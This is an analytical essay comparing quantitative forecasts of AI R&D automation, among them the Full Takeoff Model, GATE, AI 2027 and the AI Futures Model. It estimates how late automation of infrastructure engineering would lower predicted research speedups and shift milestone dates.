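I is the money spent on software research, and θ sets how productive it is. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. A λ below 1 means that doubling the budget less than doubles the rate of progress. The equation doesn't divide the money between staff and chips, so a large experiment is part of the research budget, and no elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is needed.

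Training has its own equation:

dC/dt = D

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, and D is the effective compute that the planner adds to it at each moment, so the run grows continuously, with no start or end. *GATE* gives two reasons for modeling training this way. Training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total, and companies already train in many overlapping phases. These reasons are reasonable for a model of economic growth over many years, but the simplification removes the waiting time that matters for a single experiment. *GATE* also acknowledges that it omits "serial vs. parallel constraints", which include the kind of limit that Trammell describes.

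Neither equation has a variable for run length, utilisation or infrastructure labour, but infrastructure does come up in the discussion of compute costs. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, costs about $30,000, but a large cluster also needs cooling, fast networks, maintenance, software development and specialised staff. On this view, AI that took over infrastructure work would make compute cheaper but wouldn't make any experiment finish sooner.

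GATE also makes it hard to model infrastructure engineering as the last work to be automated, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of task. *GATE* lists this as a limitation and notes that differences such as whether work is manual or cognitive might affect how easily AI can automate it.

### A feedback loop on fixed chips

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, study a narrower question. They assume that AI already does all of one company's AI research and that the company's compute stays fixed. Any acceleration then has to come from better software. Their three equations are

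dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (b·L)^α · (c·C)^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is cognitive labour and C is experiment compute. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting conditions. The last equation creates the loop, because better software produces proportionally more cognitive labour from the same chips.

The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Labour and compute combine with an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, so fixed compute never caps research. With the same chips, 100 times as much labour raises R tenfold. Davidson and Houlden call the elasticity an important assumption. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the opposing argument that new ideas take more and more experiments to find, so progress on fixed chips eventually slows. A later section covers the evidence on this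 elasticity.

From the equations, Davidson and Houlden derive how the time for one doubling of software compares with the time for the previous one:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

At the median values, r = λα/β = 1.2 and the exponent is −0.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. The acceleration eventually ends because the model steadily lowers r to zero at an assumed limit on software efficiency, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away. The estimated chance that software alone delivers at least three years of AI progress within one year is about 60%, and the chance that it delivers at least ten years of progress in that time is about 20%.

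Large experiments do affect their estimate of r. They start from a value of 1.4 for image recognition, raise it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable, then lower it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing in their scenario. The cut is modest because, in their view, the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Leading models grew as companies bought more chips, so the extra chips didn't increase the number of these experiments that companies could run. Two more adjustments, for the fixed scale of the hardware and for returns that worsen over time, bring r down to 1.2.

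Only a variant of the model accounts for run length, and only for training new generations of AI. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, and the company uses one doubling of software progress to achieve this. Including retraining barely changes the results. The chance of making three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it.

That variant assumes better software can shorten every part of a training run. If progress became eight times faster than at the start, a three-month run would have to shrink to about 11 days. The two weeks of human bring-up in the previous section's invented example would then take longer than the run.

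| Model | How a large experiment enters | Run length | Utilisation | Infrastructure labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | experiment compute | no variable | no variable | no variable; partly among the cognitive tasks |
| *GATE* (training and software equations) | research spending | no variable | no variable | no variable; part of the cost of compute |
| Davidson and Houlden | experiment compute, held fixed | in one variant, for retraining only | no variable | no variable; AI already does all research |

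### How late infrastructure changes the starting speed

Davidson and Houlden choose a starting R&D speedup between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, rather than calculating how fast progress is when the loop starts. Since they assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months, the median means a doubling about every 11 days. A starting speed twice as high makes the whole path unfold twice as fast.

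One of the methods behind that range estimates the speedup from replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much cognitive labour. The extra copies partly duplicate each other's work, so they multiply the pace of progress by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. The extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they give a speedup of about 15.

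This calculation does not include human infrastructure engineers. Suppose again that they do 10% of the work and that AI cannot yet replace them. If research tasks must stay in fixed proportions, effective labour rises at most 10-fold instead of 900-fold. The R&D speedup is then between 2.0 and 3.2, depending on whether the gain acts more like extra copies or extra speed. With the Full Takeoff Model's σ of 2/3 between tasks, labour rises about 139-fold, and the speedup is between 4 and 12. In both cases, the loop starts more slowly than it would with a speedup of 15. A later section covers other shares and assumptions.

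Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 is already lower than 15, but for a different reason. They expect earlier AI systems to have found the easiest improvements by then. They also exclude human bottlenecks from the scenario, such as pauses to understand new developments, check safety or assess legal risk. Late infrastructure would therefore be a reason to lower the estimate further.

Human infrastructure work can weaken the feedback loop as well as lower its starting speed. If human and AI work combine in fixed proportions, better software adds almost nothing to effective labour once the human part has become the limit. If L stops growing, the equations make each doubling time 2^β times the last. At the median value of β, each doubling then takes about 19% longer than the one before, instead of 3% less. Progress slows down until AI takes over the infrastructure work or the company hires more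 people to do it. With σ = 2/3 the change is more gradual, because extra AI labour elsewhere still helps for a while.

### The forecast dates

Of these models, only the Full Takeoff Model comes with a forecast date. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the user's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. Davidson and Houlden model what happens once AI takes over all the research, without predicting when that will be.

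Davidson's 2023 summary gives a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, with 2.9 years to cross the gap. The undated *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years. It isn't clear which run of the model came later, so we can't tell whether the forecast moved earlier or later. The date depends much more on the compute needed to train the most capable AI. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31, the median date moved to 2033.

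The inputs have changed more clearly since publication. In 2023, Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, called this conservative, and estimated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency alone doubles every 6 months and that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take four years to close even without help from AI, half as long as in Davidson's simplest 2023 calculation. With these rates, the Full Takeoff Model would give a date earlier than 2043.

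## How do forecasts built around an automated coder treat large experiments?

AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model forecast when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, and how much faster research will go after that. AI 2027 predicted the date without accounting for experiment compute. The newer AI Futures Model includes total experiment compute, and large experiments affect its forecasts only as part of that total. Neither forecast has a separate term for infrastructure engineering, so the effect of automating it late depends on whether it counts as coding.

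### The superhuman coder in AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research. Its first milestone is the "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define this in *Timelines Forecast* as AI that lets a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. The agents must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing an experiment but not choosing which one to run.

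AI 2027 gives each milestone an R&D speedup, which it calls a progress multiplier:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | all coding, as defined above | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | the best human researcher's job, faster and in many copies | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 250× |
| Artificial superintelligence | virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than the best humans | 2,000× |

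Thirty times as many coders working 30 times as fast do 900 times as much coding, so a speedup of 5 assumes that something other than coding limits research. The forecasters based figures like this on judgement. For a weaker AI, for example, Lifland and Jurkovic guess that a 50% gain in productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because compute is limited.

They estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive in two ways. The first extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. In March 2025, a leading model could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and this time horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate is that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 1.5 months, about ten doublings away. At a steady pace, those doublings would take until the end of 2028,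 so Jurkovic's median date of 2027 depends on later doublings taking less time, or on AI speeding up research along the way.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds time for each way real work is harder. One difference is that real work involves handling several connected projects at once, such as "a large-scale training pipeline" and an experiment pipeline. Lifland adds a median of only 1.4 months for this, and Jurkovic 1.2, because they expect AI to have learned most of the necessary skills by then. This is the closest item to infrastructure engineering, and it covers only the software part. No item covers keeping a run going when machines fail, although Lifland adds 5.5 months, and Jurkovic 3, for difficulties they haven't thought of.

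After considering factors outside both methods, Lifland gave a median date of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. The AI Futures Project later pointed out that in these calculations, labour was the only input to software progress. A shortage of chips for large experiments could affect the date only if the forecasters allowed for it when they guessed a speedup.

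### From coding labour to software progress

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these methods with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but does not have to be 30 times as fast. The model's equations link coding to software progress through several steps.

Coding consists of many tasks, and AI becomes able to do each one when effective compute reaches a certain level. After that, AI keeps getting more productive at the task. The amount of work on task i is

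G(i) = human labour on i + (AI productivity at i) × (compute for AI coders on i)

and total coding labour is

L = [average of G(i)^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

This value of ρ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/3. Coding tasks therefore bottleneck each other more than research tasks do in the Full Takeoff Model, where the elasticity is 2/3. If AI does unlimited work on half the tasks and everyone moves to the other half, coding labour rises 2.8-fold. It rises at most 32-fold if people still have to do 10% of the tasks, and at most 1,000-fold if they have to do 1%.

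Coders who work at the same time get in each other's way, so the next step raises L to a power of about 0.5. Four times as much coding labour then counts only twice as much. Experiment compute, C, also has diminishing returns, with a power of 0.65. The two combine into experiment throughput, X, which measures how much experimentation the company gets through:

X = [α·(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

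Here σ is about 0.87, close to the Cobb-Douglas case, so more coding makes up for a shortage of chips fairly well. But because σ is below 1, there is a limit to what coding alone can achieve, set by the weight α.

Throughput is then multiplied by research taste, T, to give research effort. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, meaning that each experiment the latter chooses is worth 3.7 times as much. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, which raises the company's average. Finally, research effort improves software efficiency, S:

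dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X

Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which determines what the next AI can do. A positive β means improvements get harder to find. If research effort suddenly doubles and then grows at its old rate, the rate of software progress doubles at first, then gradually returns to its old level. Software ends up 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would have been. AI 2027's timelines model left out this effect and assumed that a lasting twofold boost to research would double the rate of progress forever.

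Slow infrastructure engineering can limit X, but it doesn't directly affect research taste, T. A company whose AI has twice the research taste gets twice as much from the same experiments. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, taste improves so quickly that, once AI does all the research, each doubling of the R&D speedup takes less time than the last, even without further gains in coding or compute. Late infrastructure would delay this feedback loop, because taste improves with effective compute, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

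### How much unlimited coding could achieve

The forecasters are very unsure how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour and today's chips. Their 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times the present pace, with a midpoint of about 20 on a logarithmic scale. The values below come from the throughput equation, with α set to match three possible ceilings on research speed and compute and taste held constant.

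| Growth in coding labour | Speedup if the ceiling is 2 | Speedup if the ceiling is 20 | Speedup if the ceiling is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.1× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| 32× | 1.2× | 1.8× | 2.5× |
| 1,000× | 1.3× | 2.9× | 5.5× |
| 1,000,000× | 1.6× | 6.1× | 19× |
| unlimited | 2× | 20× | 201× |

Even with the middle ceiling, multiplying coding labour by a thousand speeds up research less than threefold. The speedup stays far below the ceiling because the number of coders is raised to the power of only 0.5, and each further increase helps less.

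AI 2027's speedup of 5 for the superhuman coder looks reasonable by these equations. If the agents' thirtyfold speed counts in full and their thirtyfold numbers are raised to the power of 0.5, the coding term grows 164-fold. Research then goes 4.3 times as fast with the middle ceiling, 1.4 times as fast with the lower one, and 11 times as fast with the higher one. The newer model's later dates have more to do with the years before the milestone than with the speedup at it.

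### The year that experiment compute added

With median parameters, and time horizons that grow at an accelerating rate, AI 2027's first method puts the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

- About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. Besides ignoring that improvements get harder to find, the old model overestimated the speedup from partly automated coding, in part because of a bug.
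- Slower expected growth in the leading company's compute and staff adds about a year.
- Updated parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons, add another year.
- Including experiment compute adds about a year.

The last change reflects only how much compute a company has. As in the compute-centric models, one large experiment counts the same as many small tests that together use the same chip time. The time experiments take affects the forecast indirectly, because the forecasters fit the model to past progress, which includes slow launches and broken runs. But if coding becomes 30 times faster and people still take just as long to launch runs, the model will not show that launches have become a larger part of the total time.

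### The forecasts of 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward by more than a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasters' dates earlier again. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Forecast for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
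|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | none | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | none | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. These forecasts rely less on time horizons than before and more on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that coding uplift is 2 now, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation puts the automated coder in May 2028.

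The newest forecast followed a November 2026 report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

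All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Among their simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Since the superhuman researcher can do all of a company's AI research, these forecasts also imply an automated coder by the same dates.

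Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that growth in experiment compute probably drove much of the acceleration. In the throughput equation with the middle ceiling, six times as much experiment compute doubles throughput even with no help from AI coders. If Anthropic ran many more experiments because it had more chips, the forecasters have credited AI labour with too much of the acceleration, and extrapolating its contribution gives dates that are too early.

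*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors.) This is only weak evidence against an infrastructure bottleneck, because a small share of work done only by humans has little effect on overall speed until the rest is very fast. Under Amdahl's law, making 90% of the work four times faster makes the whole 3.1 times faster. That would be hard to distinguish from a factor of 4 in a company where even the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

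### Infrastructure in the equations

Infrastructure engineering could count in the throughput equation as labour, L, or through its effect on useful compute, C, as it could in Greenblatt's rule. With the middle ceiling, raising utilisation from 40% to 60% gives a speedup of 1.2, about the same as under Greenblatt's rule. But C has no separate term for utilisation or for time lost to failures.

If infrastructure is the last 10% of coding labour, L can grow at most 32-fold until AI takes over the infrastructure work. The speedup is then at most 1.8 with the middle ceiling (see the table above). If AI also did the infrastructure work and L grew 1,000-fold, the speedup would be 2.9. The next section covers other shares of coding labour and other models.

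Including infrastructure in L is a problem because the equation lets L and C partly replace each other, and more chips can't make up for missing infrastructure engineers if nobody is available to launch runs on them. However, much infrastructure work grows with the number of chips rather than with the amount of code. A company with a fixed cluster has about as many failed GPUs a week whether people or AI write its experiments, so its present staff could continue to handle them. The staff would fall behind if faster coding led to many more runs, or to runs that were harder to set up.

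In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added one delay that involves large runs. Its forecasting model now simulates the training of the company's leading AI, because better algorithms don't make that AI more capable until the company trains it with them. This somewhat slows progress after the automated coder. The delay applies only to training that AI, and research experiments still take no time in the forecast.

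A footnote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites this omission as an example of what a mathematical model can miss and suggests there may be others. Halstead therefore makes a separate allowance for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. In a quarter of the simulations, getting from the automated coder to AI that beats top experts takes at least six months, whatever the equations predict. Slow infrastructure work would fit in this allowance, though Halstead did not set the allowance with infrastructure in mind.

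### Does an automated coder do infrastructure work?

The superhuman coder's job includes any coding task that the best engineer at the company does. That clearly covers the software part of infrastructure engineering, such as writing checkpointing code or fixing a communication library. It is less clear whether the definition includes on-call decisions, such as whether a stalled run needs a different machine.

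The required speed suggests that the definition leaves out work with a lot of waiting. If an engineer spends 10% of the time waiting for hardware tests, an agent that does everything else instantly is only ten times as fast. To be 30 times as fast on average, the agent can spend no more than about 3% of the engineer's original time waiting. The stress tests that took ByteDance's engineers over eight hours would have to be rare or count as something other than coding.

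According to the AI Futures Project, a company has reached the automated coder milestone when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If neither AI nor the remaining staff could do any infrastructure work, firing the engineers would leave the company unable to run large experiments. The company would keep them, and the milestone would come later.

But AI could reach this milestone without being as good as people at infrastructure work. Suppose infrastructure is 10% of coding labour and AI can do unlimited amounts of the rest. By the model's coding equation, the company is better off with AI alone than with human engineers alone once AI can do about 32% as much infrastructure work as those engineers. The company would still keep some infrastructure engineers, because their work would increase its output. If AI learned infrastructure work later than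 other coding, that would delay the milestone until AI did the work passably, and reduce the speedup until AI did it well.

### A later date or a smaller speedup

Suppose AI masters all other coding in November 2027, Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder, but takes another year to master infrastructure. If infrastructure counts as coding and the milestone requires full mastery, the automated coder arrives in November 2028, and the speedup after that is as large as forecast. If infrastructure doesn't count, the automated coder still arrives in November 2027, but the speedup is smaller than forecast until AI takes over infrastructure too.

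In both cases, AI gains the same skills on the same dates and research goes equally fast throughout. Only the date of the milestone differs. A forecaster who moves the milestone back a year because of infrastructure and also lowers the speedup after it has therefore counted the same bottleneck twice.

The choice also matters when forecasters extrapolate coding uplift. If uplift means growth in total coding labour, and people still do all the infrastructure work, the model's coding equation keeps uplift below 20x when infrastructure is more than about 14% of coding. If the tasks must stay in fixed proportions, a share above 5% has the same effect. The trend could then look steady for months but flatten out before it reached Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder. A forecaster who excludes infrastructure from uplift avoids this problem, but must then forecast a smaller resulting speedup.

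### The dispute over Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is a critique of the AI 2027 scenario by a writer who expects superintelligence to take much longer. The main objection is that producing a better AI model involves many different activities, so the ones AI does badly will limit the speedup. In the comments, the writer gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at 40, but no help with the last 10, those 10 still make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast. That limit alone would rule out the two largest speedups in AI 2027.

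Ryan Greenblatt replied that the critic had misunderstood the milestones, which depend on the weakest skill that would otherwise hold research back. A superhuman coder has to be better than all research engineers at every pure engineering task, and a superhuman AI researcher has to be better than all human researchers. An AI that reaches a milestone can therefore do the last 10 activities too. One of AI 2027's forecasters thought this slightly too strict and would allow AI to be worse than people at a few activities, as long as it isn't much worse.

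In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic accepted Greenblatt's reading and withdrew the prediction that Amdahl's law would limit the speedup after each milestone, but considered moving the milestones to later dates. This change in the objection involved no new evidence about what AI could do.

Greenblatt also argued that AI can speed up an activity without being better at it than people, for instance by doing it equally well but 30 times as fast. This applies to reading logs or writing a repair script, but not to time spent waiting for a stress test or a restart. It also requires AI that can do the activity competently.

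Greenblatt saw compute as the important limit. A billion fast copies of the best mathematicians would presumably advance pure mathematics more than a thousand times faster, because mathematicians don't need experiments. Since AI research depends on experiments, a large speedup requires researchers to learn much more from each one. Greenblatt thought better research taste and flawless implementation could make experiments over 100 times as useful for the same compute. As evidence, Greenblatt estimated that the best employees of an AI company already use compute about ten times as well as the median employee.

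Large experiments connect this argument about compute with the one about human tasks, because someone has to get a cluster working before an AI researcher can learn more from it. Greenblatt conceded that the mix of tasks could limit the speedup from a superhuman coder, though not from a superhuman AI researcher, and doubted that it would change the result much. Human infrastructure work would be most likely to matter between those two milestones.

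The remaining disagreement was about whether AI would improve at every relevant activity at about the same time. Lifland expected fairly even progress because coding projects that last months, unlike short pieces of code, have few intermediate results that are easy to check. He thought AI that had learned to complete such projects should have general skills that help with other long, vague tasks. The critic was less sure and wanted someone to list everything that goes into producing a new model.

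Lifland's argument applies well to diagnosing a hung run, which is a long investigation with misleading clues. But some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, as the engineers who trained Apertus found. Letting AI practise on failures of a full cluster would cost a company far more than giving it millions of ordinary coding tasks. Infrastructure work could therefore be automated later than other engineering, even if it requires no harder reasoning. Practising on recorded failures and simulated clusters would reduce this disadvantage.

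### Physical work

Greenblatt expected automation to reach most kinds of work at about the same time, except for vision and physical tasks. The reply to the Amdahl's law objection therefore doesn't cover physical infrastructure work. Another participant in the debate argued that even if AI could launch and coordinate the runs, people would still have to lay network cables, check equipment, replace overheated or broken parts, reserve chips with cloud providers and wait for deliveries. Neither an automated coder nor a superhuman AI researcher could do the physical work without robots.

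However, these tasks do not have to delay each run, as Meta's Llama 3 training shows, where manual repairs were rare. If software can switch to a spare machine, a technician can replace the broken one the next day. Technicians also don't need to understand the experiment, so an AI could direct them and a company could hire more of them. The tasks become a bottleneck when a company runs out of spare machines, or when it sets up a new cluster and thousands of machines and cables have to be in place before the first large experiment can start.

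## How much does automating infrastructure late lower the predicted speedup?

Suppose AI can do every kind of research work except infrastructure engineering, and does it 30 times as fast as people. How much of that thirtyfold gain a company keeps depends on how large a share of the work infrastructure was, and on how well extra coding and analysis can make up for it. The formula for researcher uplift from the first section combines the two:

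U = [(1 − s)·g^(σ−1) + s]^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the human-only share, which is all infrastructure engineering; g is the speedup of all other work; and σ is the elasticity of substitution between infrastructure engineering and other work.

### The loss in researcher uplift

Suppose σ = 0 and a piece of research used to take 100 hours, 15 of them on infrastructure. If AI cuts the other 85 hours to 2.8, the research then takes 17.8 hours of people's and AI's time, so uplift is 100/17.8, or 5.6.

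For other values of σ, uplift can be calculated from the hours that each kind of work takes. AI cuts the hours needed for a unit of design, coding or analysis to 1/g of what they were, while a unit of infrastructure work takes as long as before. A company that wants the most research for its hours will then raise the ratio of the faster work to infrastructure work by a factor of g^σ. Uplift is the amount of research done per hour after this change, divided by the amount done per hour before.

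The table gives uplift for g = 30. The middle column uses the AI Futures Model's assumed elasticity between coding tasks (ρ = −2).

| Human-only share | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1% | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| 5% | 12 | 17 | 25 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 12 | 21 |
| 15% | 5.6 | 8.6 | 18 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 4.4 | 11 |

The term g^σ is the factor by which the company increases its design, coding and analysis per unit of infrastructure work, so it helps in judging which column is realistic. At σ = 1/3 the company does about three times as much as before, which sounds sensible as preparation for each large experiment. At σ = 1 it does 30 times as much, and all of it has to be useful enough to justify the time. That is harder to believe, so the last column is better read as an optimistic limit.

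These figures also depend on people moving to the work that AI can't do. At σ = 0 and a share of 15%, infrastructure ends up taking 84% of the remaining time, so a company with 1,000 research staff would go from the equivalent of 150 infrastructure engineers to about 840. At σ = 1/3 the number would be about 630, and at σ = 1 it would stay at 150.

If no researchers move to infrastructure work, uplift at a share of 15% is 2.6 instead of 8.6 at σ = 1/3. At σ = 0 there is no uplift, because the same 150 engineers can support only as much research as before. Real companies would fall somewhere in between. A researcher who has written training code can learn to bring up a run, especially with an AI to explain the cluster, but several hundred researchers can't all learn this in a month.

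### From uplift to R&D speedup

Greenblatt's rule converts researcher uplift into R&D speedup by raising uplift to the power of 0.55 and growth in experiment compute to the power of 0.45. With compute held fixed, the previous table becomes:

| Human-only share | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
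| 15% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

A late share of 15% therefore lowers the predicted speedup by between a quarter and three-fifths. Uplift falls by more, up to four-fifths, because compute already limits what extra labour can do.

The loss also grows with g. At σ = 0, a 15% share lowers the R&D speedup only from 1.8 to 1.6 if AI makes the other work 3 times as fast, but from 23 to 2.8 if AI makes it 300 times as fast.

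Estimates differ on how much uplift is needed to speed up AI progress. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift of about 5. By the rule, an uplift of 3.5 is enough for an R&D speedup of 2, but overall progress speeds up less. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which Greenblatt reads as about 40 and considers far too high.

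If Anthropic is right, labour matters much less than Greenblatt thinks. If a third of progress comes from larger runs, as Greenblatt assumes, an uplift of 40 doubles overall progress when the exponent on labour is about 0.25. The next table compares the R&D speedup with and without a 15% late share at σ = 0, for that exponent and for the range Greenblatt considers plausible.

| Exponent on labour | No late share | 15% late share |
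|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 10.8 | 3.3 |

The AI Futures Model's throughput equation, with its middle ceiling and uplift counted in full, gives a speedup of 2.9 without the late share and 1.8 with it. The right-hand column varies much less than the left, so forecasters who disagree about the value of labour would disagree less about the near future if they all expected people to keep 15% of the work.

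In the tables, infrastructure engineering counts only as labour. If overworked engineers also leave chips idle, the company loses compute. Losing a fifth of its useful chip time would lower the R&D speedup by a further 10%, because 0.8^0.45 is about 0.9. That loss is small compared with the one from labour.

### The cost of a one-year lag

If AI takes over infrastructure a year after everything else, the company works at the lower speed for that year. Without the lag, it would have made 6.5 years' worth of progress at today's rate. With an infrastructure share of 15% and σ = 0, it makes 2.6 years' worth, a loss of 3.9 years. The loss is 3.2 years at σ = 1/3 and 1.6 years at σ = 1. For a 5% share, the losses at the same three values of σ are 2.5, 1.7 and 0.6 years.

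The delay is shorter than you might expect from these numbers. Once AI can do the infrastructure work too, the company moves at full speed and makes 3.9 years' worth of progress in about seven months, so any later milestone arrives about seven months later than it would have without the lag. At σ = 1 the delay is three months. The delay can't be longer than the lag itself, because the company makes some progress during that year even in the slowest case.

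The calculation leaves out diminishing returns. If improvements get harder to find, six times the research effort would not have sustained six times the pace for a whole year, so the loss is smaller than calculated. The calculation also leaves out the feedback loop in which faster progress would have raised g during the year, and this omission makes the estimated loss too small. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

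### How much research work is infrastructure?

The shares in these tables are illustrative, because no AI company has published what fraction of its research staff's time goes to infrastructure engineering. Epoch AI's list of research tasks rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 to 5, but doesn't include time shares.

Anthropic probably has this figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes an index for which staff sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it and rated how far AI has automated it. But the company released only totals, without the list of tasks or their ratings, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

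The totals only loosely limit how far infrastructure could lag behind other work. According to Park (2026), a Korean-language summary for the PyTorchKR forum, more than 90% of the work was at the level "collaborates" or higher in August 2026. Epoch AI's scale has a level of the same name, at which AI does large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. If the terms mean the same, AI did less than that in under 10% of the work. But infrastructure work could reach this level and still be slow. For example, an AI that drafts every repair script is collaborating even if an engineer has to check each step on the cluster, which limits how fast the work can go.

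Anthropic found that 17% of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, were about operating software, which includes deploying it, running pipelines and monitoring systems. This figure doesn't measure infrastructure's share of AI research work, because the sessions come from users in general, few of whom train large models. It also leaves out tasks that people do without AI.

A company could estimate the late share from its own records of how staff time shifts. According to the formula, infrastructure's share of the remaining time rises from s to s·U^(1−σ). If infrastructure took 15% of time before AI and takes 60% once AI has made everything else 30 times as fast, σ is about 1/3. If it still takes 15%, σ is close to 1. Without such records, the best available guide is how published models treat the remaining work.

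### A model in which people always keep some of the work

Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), written in February, replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with 8. Kwa considers the larger model too sensitive to how time horizons grow. One parameter alone could move its date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model's first equation is

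dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^a · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents a and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human work as before. Kwa assumes the tasks AI does never slow the research, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. The term 1/(1 − f) is therefore the late-share formula with σ = 0 and unlimited g. For January 2026, Kwa assumes AI could do 25–50% of the tasks, which gives an uplift of 1.3 to 2.

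The second equation makes f rise with effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation proceeds after that. f never reaches 1, however large C·S becomes. Kwa chose this as a cautious assumption. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI eventually does all the coding.

In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of research tasks in 2032. Research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035 in most simulations, even though people never stop doing some of the work. The forecasts of November 2026 put full automation of AI research years earlier, so 2032 now looks late. The more useful result is that progress can become very fast while some work still requires people, as long as that share keeps shrinking.

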